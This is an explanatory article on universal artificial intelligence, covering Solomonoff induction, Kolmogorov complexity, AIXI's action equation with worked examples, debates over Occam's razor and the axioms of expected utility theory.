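# Solomonoff induction, AIXI and universal intelligence: does general intelligence have a short formal core?

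## What is meant by a short formal core of intelligence

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies ideal predictors and agents with unlimited computing power. Its central objects are Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting any sequence that a program could generate; AIXI, an agent that both predicts and chooses actions; and the Legg–Hutter score, which ranks agents by how well they do across all environments that a program could simulate. Each takes about one line of mathematics to define.

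Researchers disagree about what that brevity shows. If a mathematician can define an ideal general reasoner in a line or two, then general intelligence may be simple, and human brains and existing AI systems may be complex because they have to do a simple thing on limited hardware. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, noted in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that many AI researchers think intelligence is too complicated to condense into a few formulas. He disagreed "from a theoretical point of view", since AIXI is simple and seems to serve all needs. But he granted that a practical system would need special-purpose methods from the very beginning to keep the computation manageable. So even Hutter's answer depends on whether the question is about a theoretical ideal or a practical system.

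### The ideas behind the definitions

A program is a finite list of instructions, so it can be stored as a string of bits with a definite length. The standard model of a device that follows instructions is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. One very small Turing machine writes 0 and 1 alternately forever, moving right after each symbol, and can do nothing else. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine and then behaves as that machine would, much as a laptop acts as a calculator or a chess opponent depending on the file it opens. There are infinitely many universal machines, and choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language. The universal machine chosen for measuring program lengths is called the reference machine.

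For a fixed reference machine $U$, the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of any bit string $x$ is the length $\ell(p)$ of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$.

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A short loop can print a string of one million ones if it is given the number 1,000,000. Specifying that number takes at most about 29 bits, plus a constant, by the standard bound $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the reference machine changes $K$, the length of a string's shortest program, by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines' languages, though critics dispute how harmless that change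 is.

Kolmogorov complexity is a narrower notion than complexity in ordinary speech. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed fractal generated by one very simple equation. The whole set has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a single swirl inside it has more, because a program that prints only that swirl must also specify where it is. Something can therefore be vast, detailed and very capable and still have a short description in this sense.

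Bayesian updating is a way to learn from evidence. It starts with a prior, the probabilities that a reasoner gives to competing hypotheses before seeing any data. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a coin is either fair, with prior probability 90%, or double-headed, with prior probability 10%. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is double-headed, so the weights become 0.1125 and 0.1. After rescaling, the probability that the coin is double-headed is 47%. A fourth head raises it to 64%. Bayesian updating does not determine the prior probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior assigns them by including every hypothesis that a program can express and halving the starting weight for each additional bit of program.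 A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than its rival's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

To act, a reasoner also needs a measure of what it wants. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet on the coin above might win 1 on heads and lose 2 on tails. Before any flips, the chance of heads is 55%, so the bet is worth −0.35 on average, and a reasoner that maximizes expected utility declines it. After three heads, the chance is about 74%, so the bet is worth +0.21 and the reasoner takes it. AIXI also maximizes expected utility, but it considers every computable environment instead of the two coins, and total future reward instead of the bet's payoff.

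The remaining idea is computability. A quantity is computable if some program always finishes and gives the right answer, as programs for addition do. The best-known incomputable question is whether a given program will ever stop. Running the program may not settle it. A program that has spent a million years searching for a counterexample to some conjecture may find one in the next second or search for ever, and there is no general method for determining which. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable for the same reason. To look for the shortest program that prints a string, one can run all the shorter candidates side by side and lower the estimate whenever one of them prints it, but some candidates will still be running, and any of them might lower the estimate again. Like Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable, which means that a program can make successive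 guesses that settle on the answer, but nothing shows when they have done so.

### Three things that can be short

The word "short" can describe a definition, a program that someone can run, or something that training or evolution could find.

A short definition specifies an ideal but gives no practical way to reach it. The article *unbounded analysis*, from the AI alignment literature, uses chess as its main example of why such a definition is still useful. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position the way each step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could carry out that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue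 beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. But Shannon's outline had already shown that Poe was wrong about what kind of task chess is.

Hutter claims that AIXI does something similar. He pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody had managed to say precisely what those problems are. He offered AIXI as the missing statement. The comparison with Shannon is slightly too favourable to AIXI, because Shannon's search would finish on a large enough machine, whereas no machine of any size can compute AIXI exactly. AIXI weighs all programs, including some that run forever without producing any more output. It is therefore short only in mathematical notation, and it has no meaningful Kolmogorov complexity, since no program of any length would count as its description.

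A short program that someone can run is a stronger requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on AI alignment, described a superintelligence that needs "unlimited computing power and one page of Python code", and it depends mostly on the unlimited computing power. Hutter did construct a version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, that has a short description and always halts, because it considers only programs up to a length $l$ and allows each a time $t$. It is still too slow to be useful, since the time it needs for each action grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 1,000 bits, roughly 125 characters of text, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter called this factor too large for a direct implementation.

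Finally, the result of a search might have a short description. *Complexity and Intelligence* uses a thought experiment to show that such a result can still be hard to find. A program simulates an artificial biology, lets $10^{44}$ organisms compete (one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth) and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program, because running the program prints it. But anyone who wanted that organism would still have to simulate all those lives or find it some other way. Short code can also train neural networks, the programs with billions of adjustable numbers behind current AI systems. However, the training data is enormous, and the size of the finished network is not enough to determine whether it contains one compact general method or many special ones.

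In the same paper that makes the case for simplicity, Hutter described how this reasoning might fail. Mathematicians have defined a number, written $\Omega$, whose first $n$ binary digits contain in compressed form the answers to about $2^n$ undecidable questions about whether a program will halt. Hutter suggested that evolution had such enormous computational power that it could have coded something like $\Omega$ into human genes, where it would now guide human reasoning. In that case "intelligence could be something complicated", because the important part would be stored information, and nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition. He raised this as a possibility and gave no evidence that it is true.

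Most of the later disagreements are about what follows from the existence of a one-line ideal, which is not itself in doubt. To conclude that a short program can be generally intelligent on real hardware, one also needs a claim about how much computation it takes to approximate the ideal, and mathematicians have so far proved few encouraging bounds. To expect training to produce such a program, one needs a further claim about what training tends to find. Evidence for the definition does not by itself support either claim, so someone who doubts both can accept every theorem about AIXI.

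### How the theory developed

Solomonoff circulated a first report in 1960 and published the full version in two parts in 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposed four models for extrapolating a sequence of symbols. One of them sets prior probabilities by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print the sequence. Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract that the paper had few rigorous results. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin at about the same time, independently proposed program length as a measure of complexity, which is now called Kolmogorov complexity.

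Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, made the idea rigorous in work of 1970 and 1971. As the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the obvious approach of mixing all computable predictors fails because the mixture is not itself computable, so it falls outside the class it was meant to represent. Levin's framework includes machines that may stop producing output partway through. The resulting wider class of predictors does contain universal members, though their probabilities can add up to less than one. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever those are computable.

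Until then the theory dealt mainly with prediction. Hutter extended it to action in a 62-page report of March 2000, replacing the known environment in the standard equations for choosing actions with a version of Solomonoff's universal prior. His 2005 book worked this out over 300 pages. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter turned AIXI's ranking of agents into a numerical score. The paper mentions that accounts of AIXI, whose definition fits on one line, already existed in 2, 12, 60 and 300 pages.

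The current textbook is the roughly 500-page *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Hutter, Quarel and Catt. They describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book, because it teaches the background more gently and also covers twenty years of later results, including approximations of AIXI that a reader can program and test.

### Who holds what

Hutter and colleagues regard AIXI as the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior", and Hutter has long argued that it turns the conceptual problems of AI into purely computational ones. Yudkowsky compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics exercise, which is unrealistic but necessary for understanding anything more complicated. Sterkenburg argues that no universal prediction method exists, because any learner a computer can run must favour some patterns over others and will fail where that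 bias does not fit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to decide how much each environment counts. According to *unbounded analysis*, the simple ideal exists only for an agent sealed off from its surroundings, and nobody has an equivalent for one that could damage itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence and suggests that training very large predictors may be a way of approaching it, though it describes its own arguments for this as neither complete nor conclusive.

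## Solomonoff induction: predicting any computable pattern from one prior

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits one at a time. Given the bits so far, the predictor gives a probability that the next bit will be 1, then sees that bit and repeats the process. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, curve fitting and questions such as whether the next raven will be black can also be rewritten as problems of continuing a sequence.

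### Two ways to write the prior

Take a reference machine $U$ that reads its program from left to right and writes its output from left to right, without ever erasing anything. Now feed it coin flips instead of a program, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Most random strings make it do nothing useful, but some happen to be working programs. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

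$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The condition $U(p)=x*$ means that program $p$ makes $U$ print output that starts with $x$. A particular ten-bit program has probability $2^{-10}$, so each additional bit halves a program's weight. The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print $x$ if they lost their last bit. Otherwise it would count the same program again for every string of unused bits that could follow it. The probability that the next bit is 1, given $x$, is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

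The other definition starts from hypotheses instead of programs. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(x)$ to every string, and the prior is their weighted average:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad \text{for example with } w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The hypotheses here are all those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which includes every computable hypothesis. Many involve chance, such as the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time.

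The program sum can account for chance, even though each program either prints $x$ or does not, because a program can use some of its own bits as random numbers. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish programs that compute one fixed output from "samplers", which read their instructions and then treat the rest of the input as coin flips. The simplest sampler copies its remaining input to the output. If its instructions take $c$ bits, it needs $c+n$ bits to print any particular string of length $n$, so it contributes $2^{-c} \cdot 2^{-n}$ to the sum, which is the string's probability under a fair coin multiplied by a weight of $2^{-c}$.

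Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, use the same idea to prove that the two definitions give exactly the same class of priors. A universal machine reads a code $c_i$ for some other machine $T_i$ and passes the rest of its input to $T_i$. Every program that prints anything therefore consists of such a code followed by an input for the coded machine, and one can group the sum by machine:

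$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\, \lambda_i(x)$$

Here $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$ prints $x$ when fed with coin flips. The expression is already a weighted mixture of every hypothesis in the class, because each hypothesis describes what some machine does with random input. Conversely, Wood and colleagues start from any mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below, and build a universal machine whose code lengths reproduce those weights. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a set of weights.

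### A toy machine

Infinitely many programs print any given string on a real reference machine, so a worked example needs a much smaller toy machine. Suppose the data so far are 0101 and exactly four of the toy machine's programs fit them. Earlier data ruled out the others, such as a program that prints 0s forever.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Share after 0101 | Next bit | Share after 01011 |
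|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 3 | 16/128 | 76.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Print 0101, then 1s forever | 6 | 2/128 | 9.5% | 1 | 50% |
| Repeat 01011 forever | 7 | 1/128 | 4.8% | 1 | 25% |
| Copy the remaining input | 2 + 4 | 2/128 | 9.5% | 0 or 1 | 25% |

The weights add up to 21/128. All of the alternating program's weight and half of the copying program's weight go to a next bit of 0, for a total of 17/128. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 17/21, or about 81%.

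If the next bit is a 1 instead, the alternating program no longer fits and drops out for good, although it had most of the weight. The others keep their weights, except that the copying program now needs one more bit, which halves its weight. That leaves 2/128, 1/128 and 1/128, which gives the shares in the last column. The predictor now assigns a probability of 62.5% to another 1. If the bit after that is 0, the program that repeats 01011 ends up with two thirds of the remaining weight, although it started with a sixteenth of the alternating program's weight.

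An explanation that merely records the data, like the copying program, has to contain every bit it prints, so it loses half its weight at each step. A program with a real rule keeps its full weight as long as the rule holds. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly point out that a scientific hypothesis that hard-codes the observations is at least as complex as the observations, so it starts with very little weight if they are complex.

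Some programs, unlike those in the table, print $x$ and then nothing more. If the toy machine also had a seven-bit program that printed 0101 and stopped, the total weight would rise to 22/128, and the probabilities of 0 and 1 would add up to only 21/22. The usual remedy is to rescale them to add up to one. As Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so the guarantees below still hold.

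### Why the mixture never falls far behind

If a predictor gave probability $q$ to the bit that occurred, its log loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain of the right bit, one bit if it gave that bit a probability of one half, and ten bits if it gave it a probability of 1/1024. In the example, the loss was 2.4 bits for the surprising 1 and would have been 0.3 bits for a 0.

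Now compare $M$ with any one hypothesis $\nu$ that has weight $w$ in the mixture. Sterkenburg gives the proof in a form that takes only a few lines:

1. The probability of a whole sequence $x$ is the product of the next-bit probabilities along the way. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the total log loss of $M$ on $x$ is $-\log_2 M(x)$, and that of $\nu$ is $-\log_2 \nu(x)$.
2. $M(x)$ is a sum without negative terms, and $w\,\nu(x)$ is one of those terms. Hence $M(x) \ge w\,\nu(x)$. This is dominance.
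3. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides reverses the inequality, which gives $-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \nu(x) + \log_2(1/w)$.
4. Subtracting the loss of $\nu$ leaves the regret, which is at most $\log_2(1/w)$.

The bound holds on every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary, because the proof makes no assumption about where the data came from. If $\nu$ has weight 1/1024, then $M$'s total loss is at most ten bits more than $\nu$'s, whether the sequence lasts for a hundred bits or a trillion. The bound only limits how much worse $M$ does than each hypothesis, so $M$ may still do badly on a sequence that no hypothesis predicts well.

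The hypothesis $\nu$ can itself be a learning method. One example is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ trials. After three successes and one failure, it gives 4/6. The rule has a short program, so $M$ does at most slightly worse than the rule in total. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that this is true even for a coin whose exact bias is an incomputable number, because only the rule has to be computable.

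Troiani and Murfet proved a similar result for a broad class of statistical models with continuous parameters. They built a single sampler that imitates Bayesian learning in such a model and applied dominance to it. The loss of $M$ exceeds that of the model's best parameter setting by a constant, which reflects the length of the model's description, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. The size of the logarithmic term depends on the model's learning coefficient, which in ordinary models is half the number of parameters.

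### A rule that takes 20 bits

Suppose a 20-bit program prints the true sequence. Its weight is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. It predicts every bit with certainty, so its own loss is zero, and the total loss of $M$ can never exceed 20 bits. $M$ loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

The same argument works directly with the weights. The programs' weights initially sum to 1. Each time $M$ gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that fail to print that bit, and that weight is removed. The true program is never removed, so the total cannot fall below its weight of $2^{-20}$, and this can happen at most 20 times. A predictor that followed one 20-bit program at a time, and switched only after an error, would have no better guarantee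 than a limit of about a million errors.

By the same argument, $M$ can give the true bit a probability of a quarter or less at most ten times, since each time adds at least two bits to its total loss, and a probability of 90% or less at most 131 times. Rathmanner and Hutter also state a bound on the total probability that $M$ gives to wrong bits over the whole sequence, which for this rule is $20 \ln 2$, or about 14.

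None of this determines when the errors occur. A program that alternates 0 and 1 for the first trillion bits and then prints only 1s is quite short, because "a trillion" is a short description. By the time of the switch, $M$ will give continued alternation a probability close to 1, so it will lose many bits at once. $M$ does reserve a little probability for such switches. After $n$ ones in a row, the probability it gives to a 0 is roughly proportional to $2^{-K(n)}$, which is larger when $n$ has a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter note that $M$ gives an exception a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

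Real patterns may need far more than 20 bits, and the number depends on the reference machine. But the error bound need not stay large as the sequence continues. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The initial bound is correspondingly huge. After $M$ has processed one copy of the image, the rest of the sequence is easy to describe given what came before, so a separate bound on future errors is small.

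### When the source is random

If the data come from a random source, no predictor can be certain of the next bit, and the best it can do is to match the source's own probabilities. Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem limits how far $M$ can stray from them in total when the source $\mu$ is computable. Write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. Then

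$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a\in\{0,1\}} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. The result follows from the regret bound. At each step, the extra log loss that $M$ can expect compared with $\mu$, measured with natural logarithms, is at least as large as the squared difference between their predictions. A limit on total regret is therefore also a limit on total squared error.

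An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions of $M$ converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If the shortest description of the source takes 100 bits, the right-hand side is about 69, ignoring the constant. Each step at which $M$'s probability for a 1 is off by at least ten percentage points adds at least 0.02 to the sum, so an infinite sequence can contain at most about 3,500 such steps on average.

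Unlike the regret bound, this theorem assumes that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, because any physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world, and hard to evaluate. The regret bound avoids the problem by comparing $M$ with rival predictors instead of with nature. It is easier to believe that any prediction method people can devise is computable. $M$ itself is not computable, since every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

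### Does this justify Occam's razor?

Someone who passes houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 expects the next to be 4, although the prime numbers continue with 5 after 3. Most people agree that Occam's razor is sensible in cases like this, but it is hard to explain why simpler hypotheses should be more likely to be true.

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's theory explains why simple hypotheses should be preferred. The program sum treats all programs of a given length as equally likely, in the spirit of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations. But a short program can be padded to that length in many more ways than a long one, so it receives more of the total weight. This produces a preference for short programs without assuming it, which they call a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor". The convergence theorem seems to complete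 the argument, since the resulting predictor is reliable in every computable environment.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs this argument and criticises it. Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so favouring simplicity is supposed to make a predictor reliable. But by the theorem of Wood and colleagues, these predictors are also exactly the Bayesian mixtures in which a program can approximate both the hypotheses and their weights. The bound of $\log_2(1/w)$ holds for a mixture over any countable set of hypotheses, with any positive weights, so the predictor is reliable because it gave the truth some weight at the start. In Sterkenburg's reading, the argument assumes that the source is computable, in this loose sense, and concludes that the predictor works if the source is computable.

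Suppose we halve all the usual weights and give the freed half to a single hypothesis whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long. The new mixture initially gives this complicated hypothesis more weight than any simple one. It still converges on every computable source, and its regret bound against any other hypothesis rises by only one bit. It is also a universal prior for a different reference machine, on which the favoured hypothesis has a very short code.

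Sterkenburg also argued in 2026 that the link between short programs and high probability depends on feeding the machine fair coin flips. If the coin instead gives 1s 90% of the time, ten 1s have a probability of 35% and ten 0s a probability of one in ten billion, although both strings are ten bits long. Yet one can define exactly the same class of predictors using such a coin. These predictors all have the dominance property, which the proofs use, and it is not clear what Occam's razor adds to it.

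This reply refutes the claim that simplicity explains the predictor's long-run reliability. Simplicity still has a smaller role, because the bound depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. A prior that favours short programs therefore gives a better guarantee if the true hypothesis has a short program on the reference machine, and a worse one if it does not. These theorems do not address the empirical question of whether the patterns people want to predict tend to have short programs on some natural machine.

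Still, every predictor has to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But a cubic formula, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the three observations equally well and returns 9. Of all the functions that fit, exactly as many return 9 for 0 as return 0. Past success with simple rules cannot justify choosing 0 either, because expecting that success to continue is another prediction of the same kind.

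Ebtekar and colleagues concede that "simplicity" depends on the language of description, and that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose favouring hypotheses that are accessible given the information one already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is a long string, but someone who owns a copy needs only the title to find it. They give the reference machine access to all such background information, and prove that the resulting predictor's regret against any rival is limited by how much information about the data the rival already contained. A rival with next year's sports results written into its code could predict them much better, but nobody could have chosen it in advance for that reason.

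This position is easier to defend than the original one, partly because it is a weaker claim. It gives a reason to use a prior that favours short programs, which is that a predictor with such a prior loses heavily only to predictors that already contained information about the data. It does not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and it implies that two people with different background information can reasonably start from different priors.

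## AIXI: choosing actions by expected reward under that prior

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that its predictions cannot influence, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Hutter therefore models an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is a rule that turns the entire history so far into the next action. The environment is a rule that turns the entire history and the latest action into the next observation and reward. Hutter had in mind inputs as rich as video, where the same situation hardly ever comes up twice.

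If the agent knows the environment, it can find the best action by working backwards from the last step. It must maximize the sum of future rewards, not just the next one. In a series of chess games with a reward of 1 for each win, an agent that maximized only the next reward could not rank one opening move above another. AIXI does the same calculation for an unknown environment, using the universal prior in place of the missing knowledge.

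### The equation

At step $t$, with a horizon of $m$ steps, AIXI performs the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards. It is easiest to read from the inside out.

The innermost sum is over programs $q$ for the reference machine $U$. Each program is a possible environment that takes in the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far can contribute, each with the usual weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The sum measures how plausible one future is, given the actions in it. AIXI does not need to rescale the sum into a probability, because that would not change which action is best.

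The next factor is the total reward in that future. The remaining symbols alternate between averaging and choosing. At the last step, $m$, the agent will know everything that happened before, so for each possible action the formula averages over the final observation and reward, then keeps the best action. This gives a value to every history that could lead up to step $m$. The next pair of symbols does the same for step $m-1$, and so on back to the present. The agent then performs $a_t$, sees the real result and starts the calculation again. With two actions and two possible results per step, a horizon of 100 steps gives $4^{100}$ futures, or about $10^{60}$.

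Hutter also gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture, in which the agent runs every policy against every program that fits the history, adds up each policy's rewards using the programs' weights, and follows the policy with the highest total.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far. The second lever always gives 0 under a 3-bit program and 1 under a 5-bit program. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1.

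A single pull of the second lever pays 0.2 on average, so with one step left AIXI pulls the first. With more steps left, a pull of the second lever is also useful as a test. If it pays 1, the agent keeps pulling it and collects $m$ in total. If it pays 0, the agent goes back to the first lever and collects 0.5 at each of the remaining $m-1$ steps. Trying the second lever first is therefore worth

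$$0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4$$

on average, against $0.5m$ for staying with the first. The two are equal at $m=4$, and AIXI explores when $m$ is above 4. With ten steps left, the comparison is 5.6 against 5. Each step of delay before the test costs 0.1, so AIXI makes the test at once.

AIXI explores without a curiosity bonus in its equation because it chooses its second action after seeing the result of the first. An agent that had to choose all its pulls in advance would expect 0.5 from every pull of the first lever and 0.2 from every pull of the second, so it would never pull the second.

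The example also shows how much can depend on the horizon, which Hutter calls the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. An infinite horizon can be disastrous. In one of his examples, an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row can then take $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100. The longer its life, the longer it should work first, so an immortal agent puts off its holiday for ever and gets no reward. This happens even if the agent knows the rule from the start, so better prediction would not help. Discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, avoids the problem, but someone has to choose the rate.

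### What the mathematics guarantees

No policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the expectation uses the universal prior. This property, called Bayes-optimality, is true by construction because AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes this expectation. Hutter points out that statisticians often accept this kind of optimality. For example, many regard the policy with the highest expected winnings under a uniform prior as the solution to the standard problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown odds.

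Bayes-optimality does not guarantee success in the agent's true environment. If the 3-bit program were changed so that pulling the second lever made both levers give 0 reward forever, trying that lever would have an expected total reward of $0.2m$, compared with $0.5m$ for staying with the first. AIXI would therefore never try it, however long the horizon. If the 5-bit program were the true one, AIXI would get half the reward it could have had and never see evidence of its mistake, because its predictions about the first lever would be perfect. Solomonoff's convergence theorem carries over to AIXI only for the results of actions the agent takes, but a good choice also depends on the results of actions it avoids.

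Some of these failures are unavoidable for any agent. Hutter describes two environments in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to no reward ever again. The environments differ only in which action does which, so no policy can do well in both. In another of his examples, only one of many possible actions ever earns a reward. A predictor makes at most 20 errors on a sequence with a 20-bit rule, as the previous section explained, but an agent that has to guess a random 20-bit password may need about a million attempts. So no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend only on the complexity of its environment.

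Hutter proved two weaker results. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He considers this a minimum requirement. The second applies to narrower classes of environments, such as repeated games, in which a single policy eventually achieves the best possible average reward in every environment. In such a class, an agent that maximizes expected reward under a mixture of the environments also achieves this.

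He also claimed without proof in 2003 that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every problem "of relevance". Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, report that convergence to optimal behavior is not guaranteed, because some universal priors prevent it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a broader result from 2011, when Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that every policy that never acts at random, including AIXI, has some environment in which it keeps falling short of the best achievable value by almost a quarter of the possible range.

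Extra exploration can restore convergence. One method, Thompson sampling, picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that never stops exploring will eventually try an action that ruins everything. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) notes that agents which meet the stricter standards of convergence "die with certainty". So it is not obvious that AIXI should explore more than it does.

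According to Arbital's *AIXI*, an article from the alignment literature, AIXI could "to a first approximation" solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilization could. This is plausible when evidence is easy to get and mistakes are reversible, but no theorem proves it for problems in general.

### Why maximize expected utility?

Hutter assumes, without arguing at length, that an agent should maximize expected utility. His main reason is that most or all known aspects of intelligence can be described as maximizing some utility function. The usual arguments for maximizing expected utility rest on two theorems from the mid-twentieth century.

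The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They made four assumptions about a person's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
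- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers "A if heads, C if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails", whatever C is.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions, we can assign a utility to every outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

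In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for known probabilities. He considered acts, such as taking an umbrella, whose outcomes depend on the unknown state of the world. He derived a utility for each outcome and a probability for each event from seven assumptions about preferences between acts. Someone who satisfies these assumptions therefore chooses as if they had a prior and maximized expected utility. The best-known assumption is the sure-thing principle, which resembles the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. Savage also assumed that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

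People often violate these assumptions. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a certain million and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people who take the certain million also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each, so these choices violate independence. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black has a probability below one third, and the second implies that it has a probability above one third.

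Defenders of the theorems reply that these choices are errors, and that the assumptions describe how people should choose. Savage made Allais's two choices himself, then decided on reflection that the second was a mistake. Critics answer that it can be reasonable to care about certainty, or to avoid bets with unknown odds.

Transitivity is the easiest of the assumptions to defend, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with. Completeness is harder to defend. A person may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, and they are not simply indifferent if a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle the choice. They can still avoid being exploited by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

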